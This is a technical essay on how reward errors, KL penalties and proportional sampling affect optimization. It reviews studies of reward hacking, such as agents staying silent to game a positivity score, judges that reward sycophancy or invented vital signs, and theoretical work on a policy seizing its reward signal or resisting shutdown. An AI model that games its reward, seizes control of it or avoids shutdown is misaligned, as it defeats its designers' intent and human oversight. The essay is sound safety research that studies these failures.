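Write the logarithm of the measured reward as $\log R(x)=v(x)+\varepsilon(x)$, where $v$ is the option's true value and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The sampler gives option $x$ a weight of $b(x)e^{v(x)}e^{\varepsilon(x)}$. Adding up the weights of all options that share a true value $v$ gives the chance that the sampler picks one of them:

$$P_p(v)=\frac{P_b(v)\,e^{v}\,E_b[e^{\varepsilon}\mid v]}{E_b[e^{v+\varepsilon}]}.$$

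If $v$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent under the base distribution, the average of $e^\varepsilon$ is the same at every level of true value, and the denominator splits into $E_b[e^v]\,E_b[e^\varepsilon]$. The error then cancels:

$$P_p(v)=\frac{P_b(v)\,e^{v}}{E_b[e^{v}]}.$$

This is the distribution of true value that perfect rewards would produce. The proof assumes only that $E_b[e^\varepsilon]$ is finite, or $E_b[e^{\varepsilon/\lambda}]$ at temperature $\lambda$.

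For example, suppose 10% of options are good, with a true reward of 10, and the rest have a true reward of 1. A faulty scorer multiplies the reward of 1% of options by 100, regardless of their quality. The sampler picks a good option 52.6% of the time, with or without the fault. But overrated options make up 50.3% of its picks, compared with 1% under the base distribution, so the measured scores are much higher than the true rewards.

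The cancellation applies to the population of options as a whole, not to each pair. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning image generators, points out that the odds between any two options with equal base probability depend only on their measured rewards, so a misranked pair gets the wrong odds.

Independent errors also add KL divergence without adding true value. If the true value $v$ and the error $\varepsilon$ are normally distributed with the same variance, half of the sampler's divergence from the base comes from favoring options whose reward overstates their true value. The sampler then gains 71% as much true value as it would with perfect rewards and the same total divergence.

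### A few enormous errors

The average of $e^{\varepsilon/\lambda}$ can be finite at one temperature and infinite at another. Suppose the scorer multiplies each true reward by a random factor that exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, for $t$ above 1. The average factor is 1.5, so sampling in proportion to reward is safe. But GFlowNet researchers working with molecules often raise the rewards to a power. If that power is four, which corresponds to $\lambda = 1/4$, the average that matters is that of the factor's fourth power, which is infinite.

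With a finite list of options, every average is finite, but an extreme error can still determine which option the sampler picks. Take a million equally likely options with similar true values. If the errors in log reward are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the largest is about 4.9, and the sampler picks the option with that error less than once in ten thousand draws. Suppose instead that the error in log reward exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. The largest error is then typically around 100 and the next around 80, so the sampler picks the most overrated option nearly every time. Since the errors are independent of quality, that option is on average no better than a random draw from the base.

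*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this problem for language models trained with a KL penalty. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.) The paper's reward corresponds to $\log R$ here. The paper defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. If $\varepsilon$ is heavy-tailed, $E_b[e^{\varepsilon/\lambda}]$ is infinite at every temperature.

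They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, some policy has an average reward as high as anyone likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as anyone likes. The construction takes the outputs with rewards above a threshold $t$ and raises their total probability to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average reward, while the KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{P_b(\text{reward}>t)},$$

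which goes to zero as $t$ grows, because the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$.

With the $t^{-3}$ tail, a policy can raise the average reward by 10 by producing outputs with rewards above 10,000 once in 1,000 draws, at a KL divergence of 0.02 from the base model. For the same gain with a threshold of a million, the divergence is only 0.0003. If the rewards were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require a divergence of 50. In the heavy-tailed case, the policy almost always behaves like the base model, so the average true value of its outputs hardly changes, provided that true value is light-tailed.

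When the tails are light, a bound on KL divergence also bounds the average reward. If the error is also independent of true value, and true value has no upper bound, Kwa and colleagues prove that the optimal policy's true value grows without bound as the penalty weakens. The factorization gives the same result in one step, since the optimal policy weights true value by $e^{v/\lambda}$, which favors high values more strongly as $\lambda$ falls. It also shows that the limit $\lambda \to 0$ only makes sense if $E_b[e^{\varepsilon/\lambda}]$ is finite for every $\lambda > 0$. Normal errors meet this condition, but errors with an exponential tail do not, even though that tail also counts as light.

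The heavy-tail result concerns some high-scoring policies, not the optimum of the penalized objective. When the reward is heavy-tailed, $Z_b$ is infinite, so the objective is unbounded above and has no Boltzmann optimum. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their low-KL policies are only one of many families. They think training is more likely to increase both reward and KL divergence, which could still let true value rise.

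On a finite list the optimum does exist, but it differs greatly from those policies. Among the million options above, a policy that picks the most overrated one 1% of the time gains about 0.9 on the penalized objective and has a KL divergence of 0.08. The exact optimum picks that option almost every time, gains about 85, and has a KL divergence of 13.8. A developer who monitored KL divergence would therefore notice the optimum but could easily miss the 1% policy.

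Other ways of selecting for high scores have the same problem. Kwa and colleagues also consider a quantilizer, which draws at random from everything above a reward threshold. If the errors are independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, raising the threshold eventually returns average true value to its level under the base, because a very high score most likely comes from one huge error. The quantilizer's cap on hidden harm still holds, but the designer takes on extra risk with no gain in average true value.

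Bounding the reward prevents these failures but can create others. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading system's real profits are heavy-tailed, but clipping its rewards removes the incentive to increase its largest gains or reduce its largest losses.

One study tested two real reward models for heavy tails, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a larger one called Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 strings of random word fragments, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that Starling's scores on the random strings were ambiguous.

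They also ran an automated search for high-scoring strings, because random samples rarely include extreme scores. The best string scored 2.57 above the base model's average, but Llama would write it with a probability of about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain 0.026 in average reward, far too little to justify a KL divergence of 13.35.

This suggests that the errors of these two models are also light-tailed, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings. If so, heavy tails don't explain the best-known pre-2025 evidence on reward errors, a set of curves by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which true reward rises and then falls with more optimization. Kwa and colleagues attribute those curves to errors that depend on true value.

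### Errors that depend on the option

Without independence, the sampler multiplies the share of each level of true value by an extra factor, $E_b[e^\varepsilon\mid v]$. This factor can be large even if the error in log reward averages zero, because the exponential gives more weight to overestimates than to underestimates. For normal errors with standard deviation $s$, it is $e^{s^2/2}$. If a scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 1 on familiar options and 3 on strange ones, the strange options get $e^4$ (about 55) times as much extra weight because their errors vary more. At $\lambda=1/2$, they get about 9 million times as much.

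In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true value is standard normal. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for options with a true value between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. As the minimum measured score rises, almost everything accepted comes from the middle group. The average true value of accepted options then tends to 1, because a higher true value still helps within the group. Kwa and colleagues state that the limit is 0, but their point still holds, since stricter selection can never raise the average past 1. A Boltzmann sampler is similarly limited. Its average true value is 0.46 at $\lambda=1$ and 0.49 at $\lambda=1/2$, where perfect rewards would give 1 and 2.

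Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that as a sampler tilts more strongly toward an imperfect score, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. A rise followed by a fall is reward hacking, and they call the turning point the hacking threshold. Their theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too general, because if true reward rises and falls several times as the measured score increases, its average under the sampler can also change direction several times. If true reward has a single peak as the score increases, the conclusion holds, and a developer with some examples of true reward can find the best temperature with a simple search.

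Combining several scorers helps only with the errors they don't share. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) works this out for questions with two possible answers. Suppose each scorer's log odds for the correct answer are normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. Picking the answer one scorer rates higher is right 69% of the time. With enough independent scorers, accuracy approaches 100%, but with a correlation of 0.25 between them it can't exceed 84%, however many there are. Sampling is less accurate than picking in this model. Drawing an answer according to one scorer's odds is right about 65% of the time.

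None of this depends on imperfect training, as a recent measurement of an exact Boltzmann optimum confirms. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) asked a language model trivia questions after a user had expressed belief in a wrong answer. They allowed only the correct answer and the user's answer so that they could compute the optimum directly. The flawed reward came from the same model, acting as a judge with instructions to favor agreement with the user. The original model was wrong 3.1% of the time, while the KL-regularized optimum at $\lambda=1/4$ was wrong 37.7% of the time.

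They then replaced the judge's scores with true scores on a limited number of answers. When they chose those answers by sampling from the original model, the error rate was still above 33% after 256 labels, because 97% of the samples were correct answers that the judge had not overrated. When they instead sampled from the distribution optimized against the judge, shifted further toward rare outputs, 256 labels reduced the error rate to 2.1%. Checking a reward on typical outputs of the base model can therefore miss the errors that matter after optimization.

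### When the base is only an imitation

Relying on a KL penalty also means assuming that it is safe to stay close to the base distribution. For a language model, the base is a network that has learned to imitate human writing. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can stay close to such a network and still do things that the people the network imitates would never do.

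Suppose a trusted person never presses a certain button, and an imitator presses it once in 1,000 times. Imitation is usually measured by the KL divergence of the person from the imitator, which is 0.001 here, so the imitator is excellent by this measure. A policy that copies the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes presses a button that the person never presses.

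The main theorem of the paper concerns a policy that amplifies small residual probabilities, such as one press in 1,000, to get more reward. The imitator in the theorem is an ideal Bayesian. It gives every computable policy that the person might be following an initial weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of a program for that policy, and updates the weights based on what the person does.

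For any program that fits the person's past behavior, there is a second program that acts the same way until some new kind of event happens and pursues reward from then on. If the added code takes $\Delta$ bits, the second program's initial weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the first. Since the event has never happened, both programs have predicted all the past data equally well, and their relative weights have not changed. Once the event happens, the imitator must therefore still give the reward-seeking continuation a probability of at least about $2^{-\Delta}$. A policy that switches to that continuation has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about $\Delta$ bits over all its later actions.

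If the addition took 30 bits, or about 21 nats, the imitator would assign the switch a probability of about one in a billion, yet a KL budget of 21 nats would allow a policy to make it every time. A 10% quantilizer applied to whole lifetimes of behavior would make the switch in at most one lifetime in 100 million.

More training data helps surprisingly little. As the imitator sees more, the events still new to it become more complex to describe, which makes $\Delta$ larger. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

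Like Kwa and colleagues' result, the theorem shows that certain policies exist, but here the conclusion also applies to the optimum. If some policy within the KL budget earns nearly the maximum reward, the best policy within the budget earns at least as much. The same argument works for a KL penalty. If total reward lies between 0 and 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.001, a policy with a divergence of 21 nats incurs a penalty of only 0.021, so the optimum's reward can't be more than 0.021 below that policy's. The regularized optimum is therefore dangerous if, as Cohen and colleagues assume, nearly maximal reward is dangerous in itself, for instance because the surest way to get it is to take control of the reward signal.

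Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence makes the problem worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. Under such a limit, the best policy provably raises the probability only of reward-maximizing actions, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted person.

The base model in their experiment was Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's lines. The agent's reward was the positivity of the student's replies, which a separate program scored from 0 to 1. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (word fragments), and the researchers built the agent so that its KL divergence from Mixtral over a whole conversation could not exceed a set limit of 10 or 20 nats.

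The agents learned to say nothing. Each empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and the agents' silence left room for many more replies. The agents used most of their KL budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral assigned high probability to further silence, so continuing it used little more of the budget. The 20-nat agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original Mixtral teacher above the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

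A budget of 10 nats lets a policy always do what the base does once in $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a real teacher repeatedly answers a student with silence in even one conversation in 22,000, so the agent was probably further from real teachers than from their imitator. Silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, which suggests that developers should track total KL divergence rather than divergence per token. The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can steer an imitator into simple, unhumanlike behavior with little KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test the further claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple in general.

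One proposal is a more pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of the most plausible models of the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one model gives three actions probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0%, and another gives 60%, 30% and 10%, the imitator uses 60%, 30% and 0%. It asks a human for help the remaining 10% of the time. As long as the true model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is therefore within the same divergence of the person, and it cannot take an action that the person would never take.

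The exact method needs an unrealistic amount of computation, and nobody has a good approximation for language models. People would have to remain available because the system would sometimes refuse to act, although it would ask for help less often over time. Staying this close to human behavior could also limit what a very capable system achieves, which Cohen and colleagues accept in order to avoid catastrophe.

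### Reward hacking in training runs

Real training runs stop short of the exact optimum, so the theory only partly predicts what a KL penalty does in them. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained two small models on grade-school mathematics problems. The reward came either from a fixed rule or from a weak language-model judge that could see the correct answer. They compared no penalty, a KL penalty, and gradient regularization, which steers training toward solutions where small changes to the model hardly change the reward. These are the resulting accuracies in percent:

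| Training | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

When the judge supplied the reward, the larger model's accuracy collapsed without a KL penalty. In the smaller model's runs, some answers were full of extra brackets and invented web-page tags, which the judge wrongly rewarded. With the penalty, the larger model didn't collapse, but its accuracy was still 17 points below what it reached with the rule. With the rule, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points.

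Ackermann and colleagues also tried periodically resetting the reference model to the current model. In theory, the optimum after $i$ resets is the same as with a single penalty $i$ times weaker. But on a summarization task, resets beat every fixed penalty weight they tried. Two procedures with the same theoretical optimum can therefore differ in how much they exploit a reward model.

A KL penalty gives only limited protection against a wrong reward because it controls how far a policy moves but not in which direction (*Verifier Errors in RLVR*, 2026). *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" and recommends correcting the reward instead. It also notes that some recent large-scale training of reasoning models has dropped the penalty.

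Correcting the reward works only if the developer finds the right errors. Dandapanthula and colleagues trained a model to write clinical notes for a judge that rewarded completeness. The judge overrated notes with invented vital signs. The researchers revised its instructions after comparing its scores with a stronger model's on eight notes. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose during training from 1.6% to 19.8% when the eight notes came from the original model, but fell to 1.0% when they came from the researchers' alternative distribution. The study used the stronger model in place of physicians, so the quality ratings are only as reliable as that model.

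With a pass-or-fail reward, the exact optimum multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, so wrong answers that the checker accepts make up the same share of accepted answers as they did in the base model. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested this prediction on 64 multiplication problems with 100 possible answers each, using a tiny network whose probabilities they could compute exactly. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one designated wrong answer. Before training, about 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong.

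Training without a KL penalty produced wrong-answer shares both above and below the prediction. When a different wrong answer was rewarded on each problem, the share fell to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer was rewarded on all 64 problems, the share averaged 16.0%, with large differences between runs, and at a higher learning rate it rose by 60 points. This happens because one network handles all the problems. Rewarding a wrong answer on one problem makes it more likely on the others, and training on problems where that answer isn't rewarded makes it less likely again. The pattern disappeared when Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network.

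A strong KL penalty returned the share of wrong answers to its starting level, as the theory predicts. When each problem had a different wrong answer, the penalty lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because training without it had been removing the errors. The penalty helps only if the base model's mixture of right and wrong answers is better than the one training would reach without the penalty.

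Entropy regularization has a similarly mixed record. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in small grid worlds where the visible reward differs from a hidden measure of what the designer wants. Training raised the visible reward and widened the gap between the two, and adjusting the entropy bonus didn't close it. They attribute this to poor exploration, arguing that the models were already competent enough to find a rewarding habit and settled into it before discovering the safe alternative.

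### Do reward-matching models exploit errors less?

No published experiment appears to have trained a reward-matching model and a reward-maximizing one on the same deliberately flawed reward and then measured their true quality. *FlowRL* and its successors measure task performance, not resistance to a wrong reward. *Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets* (2024) compares methods for fine-tuning image generators by measuring the resulting models' learned reward, variety and closeness to the original model, but a model can do well on all three while exploiting errors in the learned reward.

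The closest evidence comes from methods that choose among finished answers. Khalaf and colleagues compare best-of-$n$ with a soft version that picks among the $n$ answers at random, as *Q-Probe* does, favoring high scores more strongly at lower temperatures. With a well-chosen temperature, the soft version avoids much of the decline in true reward that best-of-$n$ suffers when $n$ is large. But they choose the temperature using examples of true reward, and best-of-$n$ is the soft version at zero temperature, so the soft version can hardly do worse than best-of-$n$ on those examples. The comparison shows that it helps to know when to stop optimizing, and a developer who knows this could also choose a smaller $n$ for best-of-$n$.

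In theory, an unregularized maximizer can settle on any accepted answer, including a wrong one, whereas exact reward matching preserves the base model's proportions among answers with equal scores. That would be an advantage with a pass-or-fail checker and a base model that is usually right. Reward matching has no such advantage over KL-regularized reinforcement learning with the same base, utility and temperature, because the two have the same optimum. On Dandapanthula and colleagues' trivia questions, a perfectly trained GFlowNet with that optimum as its target would also give the user's wrong answer 37.7% of the time.

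## Is proportional sampling optimization under another name?

Any distribution that gives every option some probability is the exact optimum of some regularized objective, so the equivalence alone can't show that proportional sampling is optimization in a sense that matters. A more useful test is how far the sampler's choices move outcomes toward a target. By that standard, proportional sampling does optimize. In the example with the thousand plans, it optimizes more than a 10% quantilizer and less than a maximizer. The amount depends on the temperature and the base distribution.

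### The case for yes

The proportional sampler is the unique policy that maximizes average log reward plus entropy, and PPO, soft Q-learning and path consistency learning can all train it. An engineer who read only the training code could fairly describe the system as maximizing log reward with an entropy bonus.

The designer can also redirect the sampler by changing the reward. If a chemist swaps one docking score for another, the same code produces different molecules. Nor is there a natural boundary between sampling and maximizing. In the thousand-plan example, lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 1/2 raises the misjudged plan's share from 34.6% to 98.9%. Anyone who calls the sampler an optimizer at $\lambda=1/2$ needs a reason not to call it one at $\lambda=1$.

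The forum post *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, by Korbak and colleagues, claims that fine-tuning with a KL penalty is inference rather than reward maximization. One commenter objected that the best action is not random, so a model should usually settle on the output that looks best, and that staying close to the original distribution is more of a hack. On this view, even wanting variety doesn't require randomness, because someone who wants ten different attempts can reward each one for solving the problem given that the earlier attempts failed.

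Another commenter thought that staying close to existing data is an important protection against bad feedback, and a principled choice if the model's job is to predict the world. Someone later replied that people disagree because some want a decision-maker that acts in the world and others want a model of a probability distribution over texts. I think this explanation is right, so the mathematics can't settle the dispute.

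### A fair die maximizes something too

Take any distribution $p$ that gives every option a positive probability, and let the utility be $u(x)=\log p(x)$. With a uniform base and $\lambda=1$, a rule $q$ scores

$$E_q[\log p(x)]+H(q)=-\mathrm{KL}(q\|p),$$

which is highest when $q=p$. So $p$ is the unique optimum. For a fair die, the utility of every face is $\log(1/6)$, and rolling the die is the best possible way to maximize average utility plus entropy. With another base distribution $b$, the utility $\lambda\log(p(x)/b(x))$ does the same job.

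AI safety researchers have had a similar argument about expected utility. According to coherence arguments, an agent that doesn't act as if it maximizes expected utility will make choices that defeat its own preferences. Some people concluded that advanced AI would pursue goals single-mindedly. Rohin Shah objected, and *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out his reasoning in two premises: any behavior maximizes some utility function, and not all behavior is goal-directed. For any system, one such function assigns a point whenever the system does what it was going to do anyway. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates the objection with a creature that just twitches around. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) found Shah broadly correct but considered the issue more complex.

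Adding entropy to the objective makes the problem worse. A plain expected-utility maximizer rolls a fair die only if it is indifferent among the faces, and in that case always choosing six is just as good. With entropy in the objective, the same indifference makes rolling the fair die strictly better than any other way of choosing a face.

We also can't reliably judge whether a rule is dangerous by whether it is an optimum of this kind. With finite utilities and a temperature above zero, the optimum gives every option in the base some probability. The fair die is therefore an optimum, while a maximizer and a 10% quantilizer are not, because they never choose some of the options.

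Still, the molecule sampler differs from the die because the chemist chose the docking score before anyone knew which distribution would result, whereas the die's utility is only a copy of its probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) gives a criterion that captures this difference. It makes sense to describe a system as pursuing a goal if stating the goal and the system's power shortens the full description of what happens. For an arbitrary distribution over $10^{16}$ molecules, a table of $\log p$ is as long as a table of $p$, while a docking program and a temperature are far shorter than either.

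This answers the triviality objection but doesn't establish that the sampler is an optimizer. "Draws molecules in proportion to their score" is just as short as "maximizes log score plus entropy," and the two predict the same draws. Yudkowsky similarly says that if a coin always lands heads, there is no need to add that it wants to.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a numerical version. For a proposed utility function, they find the temperature at which a Boltzmann distribution best predicts the system's choices. The system's score is the improvement in average log probability over uniform guessing. Suppose a mouse goes toward a piece of cheese 80% of the time and away from it otherwise. The best Boltzmann prediction has an average log probability of −0.50 and uniform guessing has −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward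 the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions.

With log reward as the utility, a uniform draw from the thousand plans scores 0, the 10% quantilizer 1.33, the proportional sampler 2.12 and the maximizer 6.91. The quantilizer scores lower than the sampler because no Boltzmann distribution can drop the ordinary plans without also favoring the misjudged one. With reward itself as the utility, the sampler scores only 1.76, so log reward explains its choices better.

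A fair die scores zero for every utility function, as it should. But the method depends on which variables the utility function may include. MacDermott and colleagues note that if it may include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy can get the maximum score, even that of a coin that always lands heads. They therefore recommend looking at the system's effects on the world instead.

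In a small grid world with a cliff and a goal, the score fell as the policy became more random. It also fell as the goal region grew, since reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that the policy is optimizing for it. When the method instead searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and a utility function that rewarded only those squares fit its behavior well.

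*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) draws reward functions at random. Every policy is optimal for some reward function, but policies can be ranked by how many of the sampled functions they are optimal for. The ranking is hard to compute, partly because a tiny change in the rewards can change which policy is optimal.

We also can't use the triviality objection to predict what people will build. Some utility function would rate a twitching policy as perfect, but training that grades outcomes gives that policy a low score and changes it. Shah's argument shows that mathematics alone can't establish that AI will be goal-directed, but evidence about training could still support that conclusion.

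### The distribution, the training and the effects

Three questions are easy to confuse here. The first is whether a distribution can be described as an optimum, which it nearly always can. The second is whether the process that produced the system optimizes. The third is whether the system's outputs steer the world toward a target, regardless of that process.

GFlowNet training does optimize, since gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a network to lower a loss. But the loss measures errors in probabilities, so a network that always picked the misjudged plan would have the highest possible reward and a very large loss. Rejection sampling draws from the same distribution without training anything. Conversely, gradient descent can train a network to imitate a fair die, with outputs that favor no face.

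Whether training took place can still matter for safety. *Embedded Agency* warns that a search through a rich enough space can find something that itself optimizes, possibly for a different goal. A short program that draws from a fixed list and rejects most of what it draws is too simple to contain such an optimizer. A large trained network might contain one, even if it matches the right distribution on the training problems.

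### Measuring the steering in bits

Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power applies to effects. Rank the outcomes from best to worst and find the share that are at least as good as the one that occurred. The power, in bits, is

$$\mathrm{OP}(x)=-\log_2 P_b\big(u(y)\ge u(x)\big),$$

where $y$ is a draw from the base distribution, which represents what would happen without any optimization. Achieving the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes takes 2 bits, because a quarter of them are at least that good. Each additional bit means that the base would do as well half as often.

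To rate a rule that chooses at random, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) averages the power over the outcomes the rule produces. An ordinary plan is worth 0 bits, since every plan is at least as good. A good plan is worth $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits, and the misjudged plan is worth $\log_2 1000$, or 9.97 bits. The next table also shows the averages for a ranking by true quality, assuming that the misjudged plan is really the worst.

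| Rule | Average bits, ranked by score | Average bits, ranked by true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Even draw | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 10% quantilizer | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Proportional sampler | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| Maximizer | 10.0 | 0 |

The proportional sampler steers more strongly than the quantilizer on the measured score. But three-quarters of its 4.6 bits come from the misjudged plan, so it loses most of its power when the ranking is correct, while the quantilizer loses almost none. A large number of bits shows that a system is good at hitting the target it was given, which is a benefit or a danger depending on the target.

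How much proportional sampling optimizes depends heavily on the temperature. Measured by score, the sampler averages 1.1 bits at $\lambda=2$ and 9.9 bits at $\lambda=1/2$.

The base distribution matters too. Suppose, as before, that people would choose the misjudged plan once in a million times and otherwise choose evenly among the rest. If this distribution is both the sampler's base and the standard of comparison, the sampler averages 1.8 bits, but each of its rare choices of the misjudged plan counts for 19.9 bits.

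*Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that the measure uses only the order of the outcomes. If the last plan had a reward of 11, choosing it over a good plan would gain one point of reward but still triple the number of bits. The obvious repairs also have problems. One measures how much of the base's expected utility, above the worst outcome, comes from outcomes at least this good. Adding an imaginary disaster with zero probability to the list changes that share. If the disaster is bad enough, all the real outcomes are about equally far above it, and the measure goes back to using only their order.

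Even a random draw averages about 1.44 bits when there are many equally likely outcomes and no ties, so small scores mean little.

Commenters on both posts raised a more basic complaint, that the measure leaves out how hard the result was to get. Suppose one button produces the best possible world and another produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the first counts for vastly more bits. One commenter separates power from effort, which may help. The rejection sampler and a trained GFlowNet with the same target both have 4.6 bits of power, but the rejection sampler needs hundreds of draws per result, while the GFlowNet needs a long period of training.

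| System | Optimum of some objective? | Produced by training? | Average bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair die | Yes | No | 0 |
| Network trained to imitate a fair die | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Rejection sampler for the thousand plans | Yes | No | 4.6 |
| GFlowNet trained on the thousand plans | Yes | Yes | 4.6 |

The bits in the last two rows assume that somebody carries out the plan, because otherwise it doesn't affect the outcome. For a system that only makes predictions, the relevant issue is whether training rewards predictions for their effects.

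### Why power-seeking doesn't require maximizing

One reason to fear maximizers is that they tend to stay in operation and keep their options open, because doing so helps with many different goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, proves that many other decision rules share this tendency, so proportional sampling may not avoid it.

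Their example is a simplified game of Pac-Man with three possible endings: a ghost kills Pac-Man at once, or Pac-Man survives and reaches either a cherry or an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways, and a maximizer chooses death only in the two where death gets the 10. A Boltzmann sampler with a temperature of 1 chooses death 99.3% of the time in those two and survives at least 99.3% of the time in the other four. A satisficer that picks at random among endings with a utility of at least 3 always survives in the two cases where death gets the 0, and survives half the time in the other four.

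More generally, a rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes $A$ to another set $B$ if, whenever it favors $A$, some rearrangement of the utilities makes it favor $B$ instead. Suppose each arrangement that makes the rule favor $A$ leads to $n$ arrangements that make it favor $B$, and no two starting arrangements lead to the same one. Then at least $n$ times as many arrangements make the rule favor $B$ as make it favor $A$. In Pac-Man, $n$ is 2, because we can swap death's utility with that of either fruit.

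The theorem covers maximizing, minimizing, satisficing, Boltzmann choice at any temperature, best-of-$k$, and quantilizing with a uniform base. More generally, it applies to any rule whose choices depend only on the options' expected utilities, provided the larger set contains $n$ copies of the smaller one. It covers proportional sampling with a uniform base because that is Boltzmann choice with log reward as the utility.

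Even minimizers show this tendency, because most endings involve survival and so the worst ending usually does too. A rule that ignores utility and picks an ending at random also leads to survival two times out of three. The tendency comes from how many of the outcomes involve survival, so it is little evidence of how strongly a system optimizes.

Picking a final outcome at random is still very different from acting at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare the first to driving to a randomly chosen destination and the second to turning the steering wheel at random. They also discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player explores a temple. Far more screens are possible after 1,000 steps if the player leaves the first room, so a planner that maximizes the reward of the final screen will leave that room under most reward functions. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method,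 never finds its way out, and no change of reward can redirect it to the other rooms. Better exploration makes a system easier to redirect, so Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable systems to have a stronger tendency toward choices that keep more outcomes possible.

Counting actions instead of outcomes can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the player has five possible first moves and dies unless it climbs down the ladder. If the rule assigns rewards to first moves, the player will usually make one of the other four moves and die, but if the rule assigns rewards to final screens, the player will usually climb down.

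The theorem also doesn't extend to every base distribution. Suppose a proportional sampler's base gives death 98% and each of two fruits 1%, and the rewards are 10, 5 and 1 in some order. Death then has a weight of at least 0.98 and the fruits together at most 0.15, so the sampler chooses death more than 86% of the time under every arrangement. A lopsided enough base makes the sampler nearly "stubborn," Turner and Tadepalli's term for a rule that always makes the same choice.

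### How entropy can keep a system running

An example with fixed rewards shows the effect of entropy more clearly than a count of reward functions. If shutting down leads to one outcome with a reward of 10, and continuing leads to any of 100 outcomes with a reward of 1 each, a maximizer shuts down.

A proportional sampler with a uniform base over the 101 outcomes gives shutdown a weight of 10 and the 100 ways of continuing a total weight of 100. It therefore continues 91% of the time, although each way of continuing has only a tenth of the reward of shutting down. Spreading evenly over the 100 ways of continuing scores higher on the regularized objective (log 100, or 4.61) than always shutting down (log 10, or 2.30), because the added entropy outweighs the tenfold drop in reward.

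If the base instead gives half its probability to shutdown and divides the other half among the 100 ways of continuing, the weights are 5 for shutdown and 0.5 in total for continuing, so the sampler continues only 9% of the time.

| Rule | Continues with a uniform base | Continues when the base gives shutdown half |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution alone | 99% | 50% |
| 10% quantilizer | 90% | 0% |
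| Proportional sampler | 91% | 9% |
| Maximizer | 0% | 0% |

With a uniform base, both of the milder rules are worse at shutting down than the maximizer, and they are also worse across different goals. The maximizer shuts down only when the reward of 10 is on shutdown, which is one of its 101 possible positions. The sampler probably continues in each of the 101 cases.

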